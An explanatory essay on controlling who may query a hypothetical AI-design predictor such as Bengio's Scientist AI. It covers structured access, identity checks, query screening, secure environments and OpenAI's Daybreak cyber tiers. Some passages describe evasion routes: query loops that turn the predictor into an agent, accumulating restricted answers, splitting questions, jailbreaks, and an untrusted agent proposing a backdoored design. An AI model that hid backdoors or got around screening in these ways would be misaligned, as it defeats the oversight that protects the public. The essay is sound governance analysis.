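# Restricting who may query a model that predicts AI designs, and which questions it answers

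## What a design-predicting model is and why access to it might be restricted

A design-predicting model is a hypothetical AI system that would take a description of another AI system and estimate how that system would behave and how capable it would be. A user might submit the plans for an agent, an AI system that pursues goals by acting on its own, and get back a probability that the agent would lie to the people supervising it. Nobody would have to train the agent first. The design-predicting model, or predictor, would itself be non-agentic, meaning it would have no goals and would only answer questions.

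Safety researchers would value such answers because today the surest way to learn what an agent does is to build it and watch it. Engineers who want more capable agents would value them for much the same reason, so whoever runs the predictor has to decide who may query it and what they may ask.

### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a blueprint for a design-predicting model. It describes a system called Scientist AI, named after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world and leaves acting to others.

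The system has two parts. One is a world model, which takes in observations and generates theories that could explain them. Each theory is a set of cause-and-effect statements in ordinary or formal language. The world model keeps many theories at once and gives more weight to those that are shorter and fit the data better. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

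The other part, the inference machine, takes a pair (X, Y), where X is a question with its context and Y is a possible answer. It returns the probability that Y is correct given X. In principle that number is an average over all the theories T, each counted according to its weight:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data)

No computer could evaluate every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum over them. If two theories about how agents learn fit the evidence equally well, and one implies a 90% chance that a certain design will become deceptive while the other implies 10%, the inference machine should answer 50%. A model that relied on only one of the theories would be more confident than the evidence supports, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a safety hazard in itself.

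The inference machine is also stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one question to the next, so the same pair gets the same answer regardless of earlier questions. Its designers want this because an agent needs somewhere to store its goals and its picture of its own situation, and a lasting memory is the obvious place. They break agency down into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They aim for intelligence, limit affordances to outputting probabilities, and try to keep goals from forming.

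Questions about AI designs already fit this format. X would be a design's specification, such as its architecture, training data, reward, computing budget and tools, and Y would be a statement such as "this system deceives its overseers". The researchers who proposed Scientist AI argue that a system can predict a deceiver without being one. They also want it to distinguish "someone wrote this claim" from "this claim is true", so that it gives an estimate about the design itself instead of repeating what people tend to write about such designs. A design-predicting model is a Scientist AI, or anything else with the same properties, applied to the specifications of other AI systems.

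Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for the Scientist AI. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and choose the experiments that best distinguish between competing theories. It could also serve as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm. The action would go ahead only if that chance stayed below a threshold. Finally, it could help people build smarter AI, up to superintelligence, more safely than they could with agents' help.

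This last use makes a Scientist AI a design-predicting model. The paper proposes that human researchers ask it whether an assuredly safe superintelligent agent can be designed or whether fundamental reasons rule it out, and, if it can be designed, how. The paper advises against asking an untrusted agent, because one with aims of its own might propose a design containing a back door that no human reviewer would spot, whereas researchers could take a trustworthy predictor's answer at face value. It suggests building a safe superintelligent agent because humanity may need one to defend itself against a rogue one.

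The paper's discussion of guardrails gives a more everyday example. While a company is still training an agent, a Scientist AI could evaluate the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), generate stress tests, flag dangerous edge cases and suggest safe modifications. Those suggestions would already be design advice to the people building the agent.

### What exists so far

Neither a design-predicting model nor a complete Scientist AI exists. Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build a Scientist AI. It began with $30 million and over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. (Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, gives $40 million, probably the same money in Canadian dollars.) At the launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first, starting from open-source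 models, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading commercial systems. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms.

Funding has since come faster than the demonstration. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD 300 million from Canada and Germany for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts the shares at CAD 150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. LawZero chose a non-profit structure to insulate itself from market and government pressures, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, but governments that pay for a predictor may well expect to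 be among its users.

The main technical product of 2026 is a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which sets out conditions under which training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The paper's upper bound on that probability is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those that score about equally well on the training objective before training begins. The second is the factor by which training could raise that share. The paper argues that both should be small but concedes that nobody can compute either directly in practice. The argument also relies on a step that rewrites raw text as labelled claims, separating "someone said this" from "this is so". The paper gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm.

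LawZero's statements about its engineering support the same conclusion. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) reported a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating "core components" of the Scientist AI. LawZero's *Research* page describes work towards building the system, and an experimental paper listed there tests whether existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families can detect disturbances in their own internal activations. This work is useful, but it is far from producing a machine that can forecast what an untrained agent would do. Even a finished Scientist AI might be of little help with such forecasts, because an honest predictor with too little evidence about a new design would return a probability near 50%.

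### Two routes to misuse

The 2026 safety case covers harm from misaligned goals inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse by humans and the safety of any agent that someone builds on top of the predictor. The 2025 proposal, however, describes two ways misuse could happen.

In the simpler case, someone uses an answer to cause harm. The authors' examples include designing bioweapons, improving explosives and tailoring propaganda to sway an election. The predictor is working correctly in these cases, and its answers are dangerous because they are accurate. Every improvement in its honesty and skill therefore makes such misuse worse.

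The other case is a query loop, which turns the predictor into an agent. A program queries the predictor about what an agent with a given goal would do next. It carries out the answer with ordinary software tools, records what happened, puts the record into the X of a new question, and repeats the process. The predictor's statelessness doesn't prevent this, since the outside program supplies the memory and the goal. Bengio and colleagues add that a user could build such a loop inadvertently, which seems plausible because the user might see it as just automating a tedious job.

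Advice on how to build another agent only partly fits either description. Like a recipe for an explosive, it comes as an answer, but the paper lists help with building AI among the system's benefits. Like a query loop, it results in an agent, but one that no longer needs the predictor. An operator who notices a query loop can stop it by closing the account. Closing an engineer's account after they have obtained a good design doesn't stop them from using it, because they already have the information.

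One prediction can serve opposite purposes. Suppose the predictor puts the chance that a certain design would deceive its overseers at 4%, and its explanation is that the agent loses track of its plans after a few hours and so could not keep a false story consistent. A safety researcher would be mildly reassured, but would also learn that the agent's good conduct depends on a weakness that somebody will eventually repair. An agent builder would learn from the same explanation which fault keeps the agent from finishing long tasks. The operator could release the 4% and withhold the explanation, but the researcher asked in order to tell an honest agent from an incompetent one, and could not do so without the explanation.

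To address misuse, the paper proposes technical guardrails, security measures around the use of the system, and law. It stresses that technical solutions alone will not be enough.

### Three users and two questions

A small example makes the operator's problem concrete. The operator is the organisation that hosts the predictor and decides who may use it. Three people have asked it for accounts: a safety researcher at a university, a safety researcher whose employer is a company that sells agents, and an engineer who builds agents. The engineer is an agent builder, a term that covers anyone who would use the answers to make autonomous AI systems more capable. All three are interested in design D, a detailed plan for an agent that nobody has yet trained. Two questions keep coming up:

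- "Would design D deceive its overseers?"
- "Which change to D would make it succeed at month-long tasks?"

Letting only researchers ask about deception, and refusing everyone's questions about month-long tasks, would not reliably separate safety work from product development. The university researcher has a good reason to ask about month-long tasks, since anyone planning oversight of such agents needs to know how close D is and which modifications to watch for. The engineer has a good reason to ask about deception, because an engineer who cannot ask may unknowingly build a deceptive D. This is probably the best argument for opening the predictor to everyone. The company's researcher may also ask about deception in good faith and report the answer in an internal memo, which the company's engineers may soon read.

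Both are grey-zone questions, harmless or harmful depending on who asks and why, though the one about month-long tasks is much closer to harmful. An operator could refuse every question about AI designs, but would then lose the help with safe AI that makes a predictor of designs worth having. Answering everyone would also give that help to the people racing to build agents, who may be better placed to use it because they have the computers to try out what they learn. The case for restricting access rests on the hope that an operator can do better than refusing everyone or answering everyone.

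The operator can control use of the predictor in four ways. First, it can host the predictor on its own machines and offer structured access, which means that people use the model only through a controlled interface and have neither the right nor the means to copy it. Second, it can run identity checks, also called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify a user's identity, employer and purpose before and during access. Someone who passes becomes a vetted user, who may ask more than the public may. Third, it can use query screening, in which software or a person reviews a question and its answer before the answer goes out. Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor itself do this screening. Fourth, it can keep a query log, which records who asked what, when they asked it and what the answer was, and set a rate limit, which caps how many questions an account may ask in a given time.

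There is no predictor to test, so evidence about these controls has to come from the controls that companies already place on language models and from older fields that guard sensitive information. This evidence applies by analogy, which is weaker in some places than in others. For example, language models on the market today do not give calibrated forecasts about agents that nobody has built.

Two threats apply to all four controls. The first is insiders, the employees, contractors or partners whose positions give them access that outsiders lack. An insider at the operator might read the query log or question the predictor with the screening switched off. The second is accumulation, in which someone builds up restricted knowledge from many answers that were each permissible. Instead of asking which change would make D succeed at month-long tasks, the engineer could describe forty variants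 of D, ask whether each would deceive its overseers during a month-long task, and read the explanations for what they reveal about competence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own guardrail, which checks each answer separately and so could allow many individually acceptable answers that add up to a larger harm.

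## Keeping the model behind one controlled access point

Identity checks, query screening and logs work only if users have to send their questions to a predictor that the operator hosts. Someone with a copy on their own computer can use it without logging in, and the operator can't screen or record what they ask.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes technical and often bureaucratic controls that aim to prevent users from doing harm with a system, whether on purpose or by accident. The controls also aim to prevent users from getting around those restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

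### A file and a tool

Shevlane starts from the premise that a trained model is both a file of numbers and a tool that does useful work when run on a suitable computer. Anyone who has the file can inspect it, copy it and pass it on. A developer can let others use the tool without giving them the file, which Shevlane compares to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

A developer can limit use through the software itself or through the procedure for getting access to it. In Shevlane's example, a developer who doesn't want a language model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data, or could vet users and turn away those who intend to use it for diagnosis. For a predictor, only the procedural option looks practical, because a model trained without information about what makes agents capable could hardly forecast how they behave.

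None of these limits works if the user has the model file. The user can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, until it does what its developer had prevented. Users can also pass the file on, even if the developer chose them carefully. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the whole model turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. According to *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, apparently because Mistral had shared it with a few other companies and an employee of one of them passed it on.

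Publishing only part of a model doesn't work well either. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it until they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane concludes that no amount of "how to" information is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

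### One question from login to answer

Suppose the university researcher from the earlier example submits design D and asks whether it would deceive its overseers. If the operator hosts the predictor, it can intervene at these points:

1. At login, the operator checks that the account belongs to a person it knows and a project that is still running. It can refuse entry, and it can set credentials to expire when the project ends.
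2. The account determines what the researcher may reach. Some users might get a text box, others only a form with a field for the design and a menu of permitted statements about it. Developers building on OpenAI's GPT-3 could do something similar in 2021 by inserting each user's question into a template whose examples steered the model towards answering only questions about mathematics.
3. The operator counts the question against a quota.
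4. Software or a person reads the question and decides whether it may go on to the predictor. For GPT-3, OpenAI sorted uses into generally safe, forbidden and case-by-case.
5. The predictor itself may decline to answer, if its developers trained it to.
6. Software or a person reads the answer before the researcher does. The operator can release all of it, round the probability, cut the explanation or hold everything back for a second opinion.
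7. The operator records the exchange and sends the answer.
8. Afterwards, the operator can look through its records, close the account, change the rules or withdraw a function from everyone.

Few of these interventions are possible when the software runs on a user's own machine. Shevlane describes ways to protect such copies, including encrypted weights and networks that stop working if someone alters them, but considers such protection difficult.

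The operator makes every decision on the list, and Shevlane responds to the criticism that structured access centralises power. He replies that governments or civil society bodies could set the rules, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also doubts that handing out copies would spread power, because each recipient could use the model but would have no control over what others do with it, and people who already have money and authority might benefit most. This second reply seems strong for a predictor, given the agent builders' advantage in computing power. The first depends on somebody setting the rules. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated access programme for researchers, which would at least take some of these decisions away from the company that owns the model.

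### Answers cannot be recalled

Shevlane has two more objections to sharing information about a model. The person who shares it cannot later take it back, and the people who receive it can pass it on. He offers both as reasons to keep the model file private and let people query the model instead. For a model that predicts AI designs, both objections also count against allowing queries, because the answers are themselves information.

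AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, is a closer precedent than GPT-3. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists its predictions for proteins of the COVID-19 virus without letting them use the model. Shevlane counts this as a form of hosted deployment, since the model stayed on DeepMind's hardware. DeepMind could have stopped issuing predictions at any time, but the biologists would have kept the ones they had. Likewise, the operator of a model that predicts AI designs can withhold new forecasts but cannot take back those people have already read.

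Closing an account does more to restrict users who need to come back often. Spammers need fresh text every day, so losing access to a language model hurts them at once. The engineer can start repairing D after a single answer, but a repair often exposes another fault, and next year's design will raise questions that this year's answers don't cover. Closing the account would probably slow the engineer down without undoing any of the progress already made. Nobody can say how much it would slow the work, because that depends on whether most of the value lies in the first few answers or in a long series of them.

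This changes which of the eight points matter most. The provider of a chatbot can let doubtful requests through, look for patterns of abuse and block abusers later. The operator of a predictor has to do more before releasing an answer, when it knows least about what the user will do with it. The operator also faces the problem that Shevlane found with half-published software, because the explanation behind D's 4% is useful to both the safety researcher and the engineer.

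### How deep the access should go

So far the researcher has received only answers. Many safety researchers want more than that from today's models. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to establish the least access that would be enough for different kinds of work. They sort access into five categories:

- Sampling means sending inputs and receiving outputs, possibly with the probability that the model gave to each piece of text.
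- Fine-tuning means training the model further.
- Inspecting means looking at its internals, such as its parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights) and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input).
- Modifying means changing those internals while the model runs, for instance by switching off one part to see what it contributed.
- The last category, which they call "meta", covers training data, earlier snapshots, related models of other sizes, and facts about how the developer built the model.

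Bucknall and Trager examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of 37 papers from company laboratories, 26 used models that the researchers' own organisation had built. Only one of 18 academic papers did, while ten used open-source models. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation, which measures what a model does, worked entirely through an API, an interface that lets a program send questions automatically. None of the 19 papers on alignment or the 25 on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, did so. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access determined which projects they took on, and one said that for interpretability "you'd need everything".

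Researchers also lacked basic facts about the models. One had explained a model's behaviour by its training on human feedback, and learned after publication that it had no such training. Users of a predictor could make similar mistakes. If the predicted chance that D is deceptive rises from 4% in March to 9% in April, the researcher has to know whether D changed or the operator replaced the predictor. Bucknall and Trager ask providers to keep old versions available, which would solve this problem at little risk.

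Their findings carry over only in part, because the researchers they studied were investigating the language model itself. Most users of a predictor would instead use it to investigate D. They would need answers, probabilities, a fixed version and a record of how past forecasts turned out. A much smaller group would have to investigate the predictor itself to find out whether it is honest and has no goals. This group matters because Bengio and colleagues' safety argument depends on quantities that nobody can compute directly. They would ask for the kinds of access that interpretability researchers asked for in 2023.

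Deeper access to a model brings greater risks for its owner. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert compared these risks in a study for RUSI, a British defence think tank. The study drew on 39 experts, had support from Google, and uses three levels of access. AL1 lets an outsider query a model and see its outputs. AL2 adds partial access to internals and some fine-tuning, and AL3 gives full access, including to the weights. The study's Access–Risk Matrix rates the severity of each combination of access type and harm type. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism of the harm, "medium" that it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly.

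Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of different kinds of access to a model. They rate plain querying as a high risk for jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. They rate it as a medium risk for model theft, because a user can train an imitation on the answers (distillation), and a low risk for reconstructing how the developer made the model. Permission to read the model's internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Write access, which is permission to change the internals, carries a high risk of tampering, jailbreaks and weaponisation, which means using the model's abilities to do real damage. They conclude that write access is the most dangerous kind and that querying is among the least dangerous. They call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

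The rating of plain querying looks too low for a predictor. The matrix mostly covers harm to the model and its owner, and it is meant for evaluators who work under contract. It rates weaponisation through queries as only medium, but by the study's own definition the rating should be high for a predictor, because an agent builder would get design advice by asking it questions. The table below applies the levels to the predictor by analogy.

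| Form of access | Nearest RUSI level | What a researcher gains | What the operator risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | AL1 | Reasons why D would or would not deceive | Design advice in plain words |
| Probabilities | AL2 in a language model, but part of every answer here | A forecast to compare with what D later does | Small differences that show which variant of D is better |
| Internal states | AL2 or AL3 | Evidence about the predictor's honesty | Explanations that screening had cut from the answer |
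| Fine-tuning | AL2 | Better forecasts for unusual designs | A predictor that has lost its refusals or acquired goals |
| Weights | AL3 | Any test the researcher can afford to run | All further control |

Access to internal states needs particular care in a system like the Scientist AI, because its world model holds explicit theories about causes. A researcher who can read those theories may learn why D fails even if the operator has removed the explanation from the answer. Fine-tuning by outsiders is also a problem. Bengio and colleagues argue for the safety of a predictor trained in a particular way, and their argument would not automatically cover one that an outsider had trained further on other data.

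To address such risks, Bucknall and Trager propose differentiated access, in which more trusted researchers get deeper access, but nobody gets more than their project requires. A board independent of the company's own research could decide case by case how much access to grant. Most users of a predictor would then get text and probabilities, and a few auditors would get internal states. Probably no research project would justify handing over the weights, since the auditors could bring their tests to the operator.

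### Bringing the researcher to the model

Statistical offices have long experience with researchers who need to work on material that must not leave the building. In a secure research environment the researcher logs in to a closed system or visits a secure room, does the analysis there, and takes away only results that somebody has checked. The usual way to plan one is the Five Safes framework, which the UK's Office for National Statistics devised in 2003 for its laboratory of confidential data. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, set out its five questions, each of which has a counterpart for a predictor:

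- Safe projects: is this use of the data appropriate? The operator would ask what the forecasts about D are for.
- Safe people: can the researchers be trusted to use it properly? This is the matter of identity checks.
- Safe data: is there a risk in the data itself? The operator could offer a weaker predictor, or one without explanations.
- Safe settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use? The predictor would run on machines from which users cannot export anything.
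- Safe outputs: do the results give away anything confidential? A checker would read every file before it left.

Desai and colleagues want data owners to answer each question separately and then judge the arrangement as a whole. A secure room may make up for weaker protection of the data, but it doesn't make an improper project acceptable. Precautions can vary in the same way. Researchers on OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health records, must complete an accredited course, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* explains that researchers first remove identifying details from their results, and then trained staff check the results again.

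The same approach can work for the internals of an AI model. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells secure-enclave technology, describes a version that runs in an enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The auditor supplies the test, the developer supplies the model's weights, and only the agreed results leave the enclave. An enclave could also help a company keep a design secret while getting a forecast about it. But it would hide the company's question from the operator, so the screening software would have to run inside the enclave.

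These arrangements cost money for as long as they run. Desai and colleagues point out that anonymising a dataset for publication is expensive once and then costs almost nothing per user, whereas a restricted facility has continuing costs for staff, checks and premises. The cost of checking outputs by hand rises in proportion to the number of results. If a checker needs 20 minutes for an answer and users ask 1,000 questions a day, the operator would need about 42 full-time checkers, or users would have to wait. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* reports that the British government has committed £500 million to a Health Data Research Service built around secure environments, with another £100 million pledged by the Wellcome foundation. That is several times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero for its entire programme, though the service will do far more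 than check outputs.

Delay also harms society when it stops a valid project from going ahead. Data owners rarely consider this loss, and Desai and colleagues note that it may grow as approval moves from automatic to manual. In AI, the delay would affect some researchers more than others. *Model access for third-parties* warns of a widening gap between what employees of AI companies can do with the newest models and what outside safety researchers can do. A predictor with a long queue for outsiders and none for the operator's own staff would widen that gap too.

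Omitting the output checks saves work but makes it easier for data to leave the platform, as happened at UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data from more than 500,000 people. UK Biobank used to send copies of its data to researchers. It launched a hosted platform in 2021 and now releases new data only there, with a few exceptions. In April 2026, it discovered that someone was offering data exported from the platform for sale on Chinese e-commerce sites, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. The data did not include names or addresses. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* credits the platform with better "safe settings" but finds that "safe outputs" lagged behind, since most secure environments for health data already check results before release. UK Biobank plans to have an automated check in place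 around the end of 2026.

The response to the leak shows how little an operator can do after one. UK Biobank paused access to its data and blocked the institutions the leak came from. Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) records a member of the House of Commons asking whether that was all. The websites took down the listings, but this does not delete a seller's copy. UK Biobank plans to require confirmation that researchers have deleted older data they had legitimately downloaded, and to audit the deletion. An operator could not do even this with design advice, because engineers would still know what they had learned from it.

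A secure environment would protect some of the predictor's secrets much better than others. Nobody can memorize half a million genomes or billions of parameters, so health records and model weights are hard to take out without exporting them. A statistician usually wants an average, which is useful without revealing anyone's record, so the checker can release the average and withhold the records. But a design flaw can be described in one sentence, so the engineer could read on the screen that D loses track of its plans after a few hours, remember it, and leave without exporting anything. Secure environments therefore suit auditors who need to examine the predictor's internals, while ordinary questions about D must be checked most strictly before the answer appears on screen.

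## Checking who the users are

A know-your-customer check takes place before the applicant sees any answers. The check matters more for a predictor than for an ordinary chatbot because the predictor's operator cannot take answers back. Banks have long checked their customers to keep out money launderers, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic introduced identity checks for some users of their language models. OpenAI's programmes control who can get help with hacking and biology, so they are only an analogy for a model that answers questions about AI designs.

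### From application to revocation

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) splits access control into a review, which decides who gets in, and a technical set-up, which enforces the decision. The review starts with a written policy on which uses deserve access. Applicants could then submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists whose work could also cause harm submit their research plans to a review body at their institution. If the operator of a predictor worked this way, the university researcher who wants to ask about design D might go through seven steps:

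1. Application: the researcher names the project, the university and the kinds of questions they expect to ask.
2. Proof of identity: the researcher photographs a passport and takes a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, this typically takes under five minutes.
3. Proof of employer: the researcher supplies a letter from the university or logs in through its computer system. A passport doesn't show where anyone works, and Anthropic's check doesn't accept student cards or employee badges.
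4. Stated purpose: the researcher explains what the answers are for, and the operator looks for a grant, a supervisor or earlier papers that fit the explanation.
5. Tier: the operator decides which questions the researcher may ask and how much of each answer they may see.
6. Renewal: the researcher proves all this again after a set time, because a person may move from a university to an agent company without changing passports.
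7. Revocation: the operator closes the account if the researcher breaks the rules, leaves the project or turns out to have lied.

The evidence behind these steps varies a lot in quality. A government vouches for a passport, but only the employer vouches for a letter of employment. The operator cares most about the applicant's purpose, but the evidence for that is mostly the applicant's own word.

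### Matching credentials to questions

Most questions don't need the full procedure. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that each category of sensitive content require its own credential. Experts in a field would sort its topics by risk and choose a check for each category. When the model produces an answer, software would identify the answer's category and look up whether the user holds the right credential. A user without it would be refused and told which check would unlock the answer. If the software couldn't clearly identify the category, the provider could log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before sending it.

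In Wybitul's example, from research on pathogens, anyone could ask about basic biology. Users would have to pass an identity check to see protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method. They would need a biosafety certificate to ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to help a virus escape the immune system might both ask that last question in the same words.

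Current models try to identify legitimate users from the conversation, but anyone can claim to be a vaccine researcher, and a credential is harder to fake. Wybitul therefore proposes that models refuse grey-zone questions by default and answer them only for users with a credential. This would also hinder attackers who split a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces, since they would need a credential to ask those too.

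Wybitul argues that where a provider already refuses grey-zone questions, the scheme can only help legitimate users, who can either accept the refusal or go through the check. The argument holds for a predictor whose operator would otherwise refuse every question about AI designs. But each person the operator admits is a new risk. Wybitul answers that providers can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That may be true where strict checks exist, but it is much less obvious for AI designs.

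Proving identity costs too little to be an obstacle. Wybitul estimates a one-time cost of under $2 per user, although the price list cited for one of the services, Stripe Identity, starts at $2. Checking 5,000 users would cost about $10,000, far less than the wages of staff who check answers by hand.

Wybitul also estimates how many people such a scheme would inconvenience. Anthropic had published a dataset of a million anonymised conversations with its Claude models, grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "bacteria", "immune" or "patho", excluding those with fragments such as "nutri" or "agric", and got 0.85% of requests. On this estimate, a badly calibrated system that required credentials for every question about pathogens would affect at most that share. For comparison, one of Anthropic's existing filters wrongly refuses around 0.5%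 of queries.

The 0.85% figure is rough. The keyword search covered only topic names, so it would miss a question about viruses inside a topic named after programming, while the keyword "neuro" would bring in many conversations unrelated to pathogens. The data came from the free and Pro versions of Claude, so it excludes companies that connect their own software to the model. Even if the true figure were three times as high, about 97% of requests would go through as before.

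People would use a predictor to ask about AI designs, so nearly all its users would need a credential for nearly everything they asked. The operator could exempt textbook questions about how agents learn, but people can answer those without a predictor.

There is also no obvious credential for the highest tier. Biology has official certificates for laboratories and staff who handle dangerous organisms, and Wybitul relies on them for the riskiest category, but nobody issues a comparable licence for handling the designs of AI agents. The operator could ask for a university post or a record of published safety research, but these show where people work and how skilled they are, and skilled people are also best able to use an answer. Wybitul worries that requiring certificates would shut out honest researchers in countries that don't issue them, and suggests manual approval as a stopgap. For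 a predictor, manual approval would probably be the normal route for a long time.

### How OpenAI admits security specialists

OpenAI runs a scheme of this kind for cybersecurity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from the code's owner, who wants to repair them, or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI's filters had been hindering the owners. The programme offered individuals an automated identity check, after which the filters would interfere less, and invited a limited number of organisations to use more permissive models.

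In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it aimed to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These targets don't show how many people it admitted or turned away. OpenAI also said that it wanted clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity verification, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

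OpenAI reorganised the programme in August under the name Daybreak, with two levels above ordinary use. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reported how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several software flaws into one attack. The table gives those results and the conditions of access as of November.

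| Level | Who may apply | What the user gains | Advanced requests completed (August test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No special application | General models with the usual safeguards | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Specialised hacking models and fewer refusals on general ones | 95.0% |

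Blue removes the filters around the model, which helps with everyday defensive work such as analysing malware, but the model itself still refuses almost all the advanced requests. Nearly all of the increase in help with those requests comes at Red, where users get a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less. The most dangerous added help therefore goes almost entirely to organisations that pass a closer review, rather than to people who only prove their identity.

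According to OpenAI's guide to the programme, an individual who wants Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid account. The applicant sets up two secure ways of signing in, at least one of them a physical security key, a small device that proves the person logging in has it with them. The applicant then goes through an identity check. OpenAI may still refuse access after that, and neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval. The extra permissions stay off until an approved user switches them on, and in a company an administrator can limit them to particular staff or projects.

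One-off identity checks establish who applied for an account, but not who is using it six months later. The key partly fixes this, because a thief with a stolen password cannot use the account without the physical key. But vetted users can still lend someone the key or type in a colleague's question. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to get a key or lose their access. OpenAI let those who got one keep their access without necessarily learning whether they had changed jobs.

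OpenAI's criteria require more judgment than its April announcement suggested. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security firm will find that ability easier to show than a student will. By November, even organisations with Red access needed a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most capable model in the programme.

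Similar rules for a predictor could favour agent builders over independent researchers. In cybersecurity, large established firms are often the defenders OpenAI most wants to reach, but among those who would ask about agent designs, such firms are often agent builders. They have lawyers to complete the forms, administrators to manage accounts and money to spend, whereas a university researcher may be applying alone. An operator that copied OpenAI's tiers would therefore need to make independence from agent builders a separate criterion.

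OpenAI also lets approved partners, including Accenture, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, use its models on behalf of clients. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), only the partner has access to the models, and the client benefits from the partner's work. A client who receives a list of flaws in its own software therefore can't use the model to attack someone else's. But if a consultancy questioned a predictor for an agent company, its report would contain the advice that the predictor's operator wanted to keep from that company.

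Permission is also easier to check in cybersecurity than it would be for a predictor. Users of Daybreak may test only systems that they own or have permission to test. OpenAI acknowledged in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that wider access depends on greater confidence in who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. These are hard to establish, but a computer system at least has an owner who can confirm that a test is legitimate. Design D may be a plan that the engineer drew up last week, so there may be no one else who can confirm that a question about it is legitimate. The operator could accept questions only from a design's own developer, but this would admit the engineer and exclude the university researcher who wants to examine D from outside.

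### Mistakes and appeals

In August 2026, some security researchers lost access to OpenAI's programme though they had done nothing wrong. Five of them told the news site TechCrunch about it, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. The timing looked suspicious because OpenAI had just paused part of its model training over security concerns. OpenAI told one of the researchers that the company was at fault.

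OpenAI gave the same explanation on its help page. It apologised for an error in the verification process and said it had removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. SentiSense reported that users could restore their access by proving their identity again, but according to OpenAI, they had to reapply under the current requirements and weren't guaranteed to regain access.

At the time, the help page also stated that applicants who failed verification could neither try again nor appeal, and that support staff could not override or explain a result. An operator might want such a rule because impostors can learn from explanations what to change. But the rule also harms honest people. A safety researcher halfway through a year-long study of D could lose access to the predictor because of a software fault. An operator could limit the harm by letting existing projects continue at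 a lower tier while someone other than the original reviewer looks at the case.

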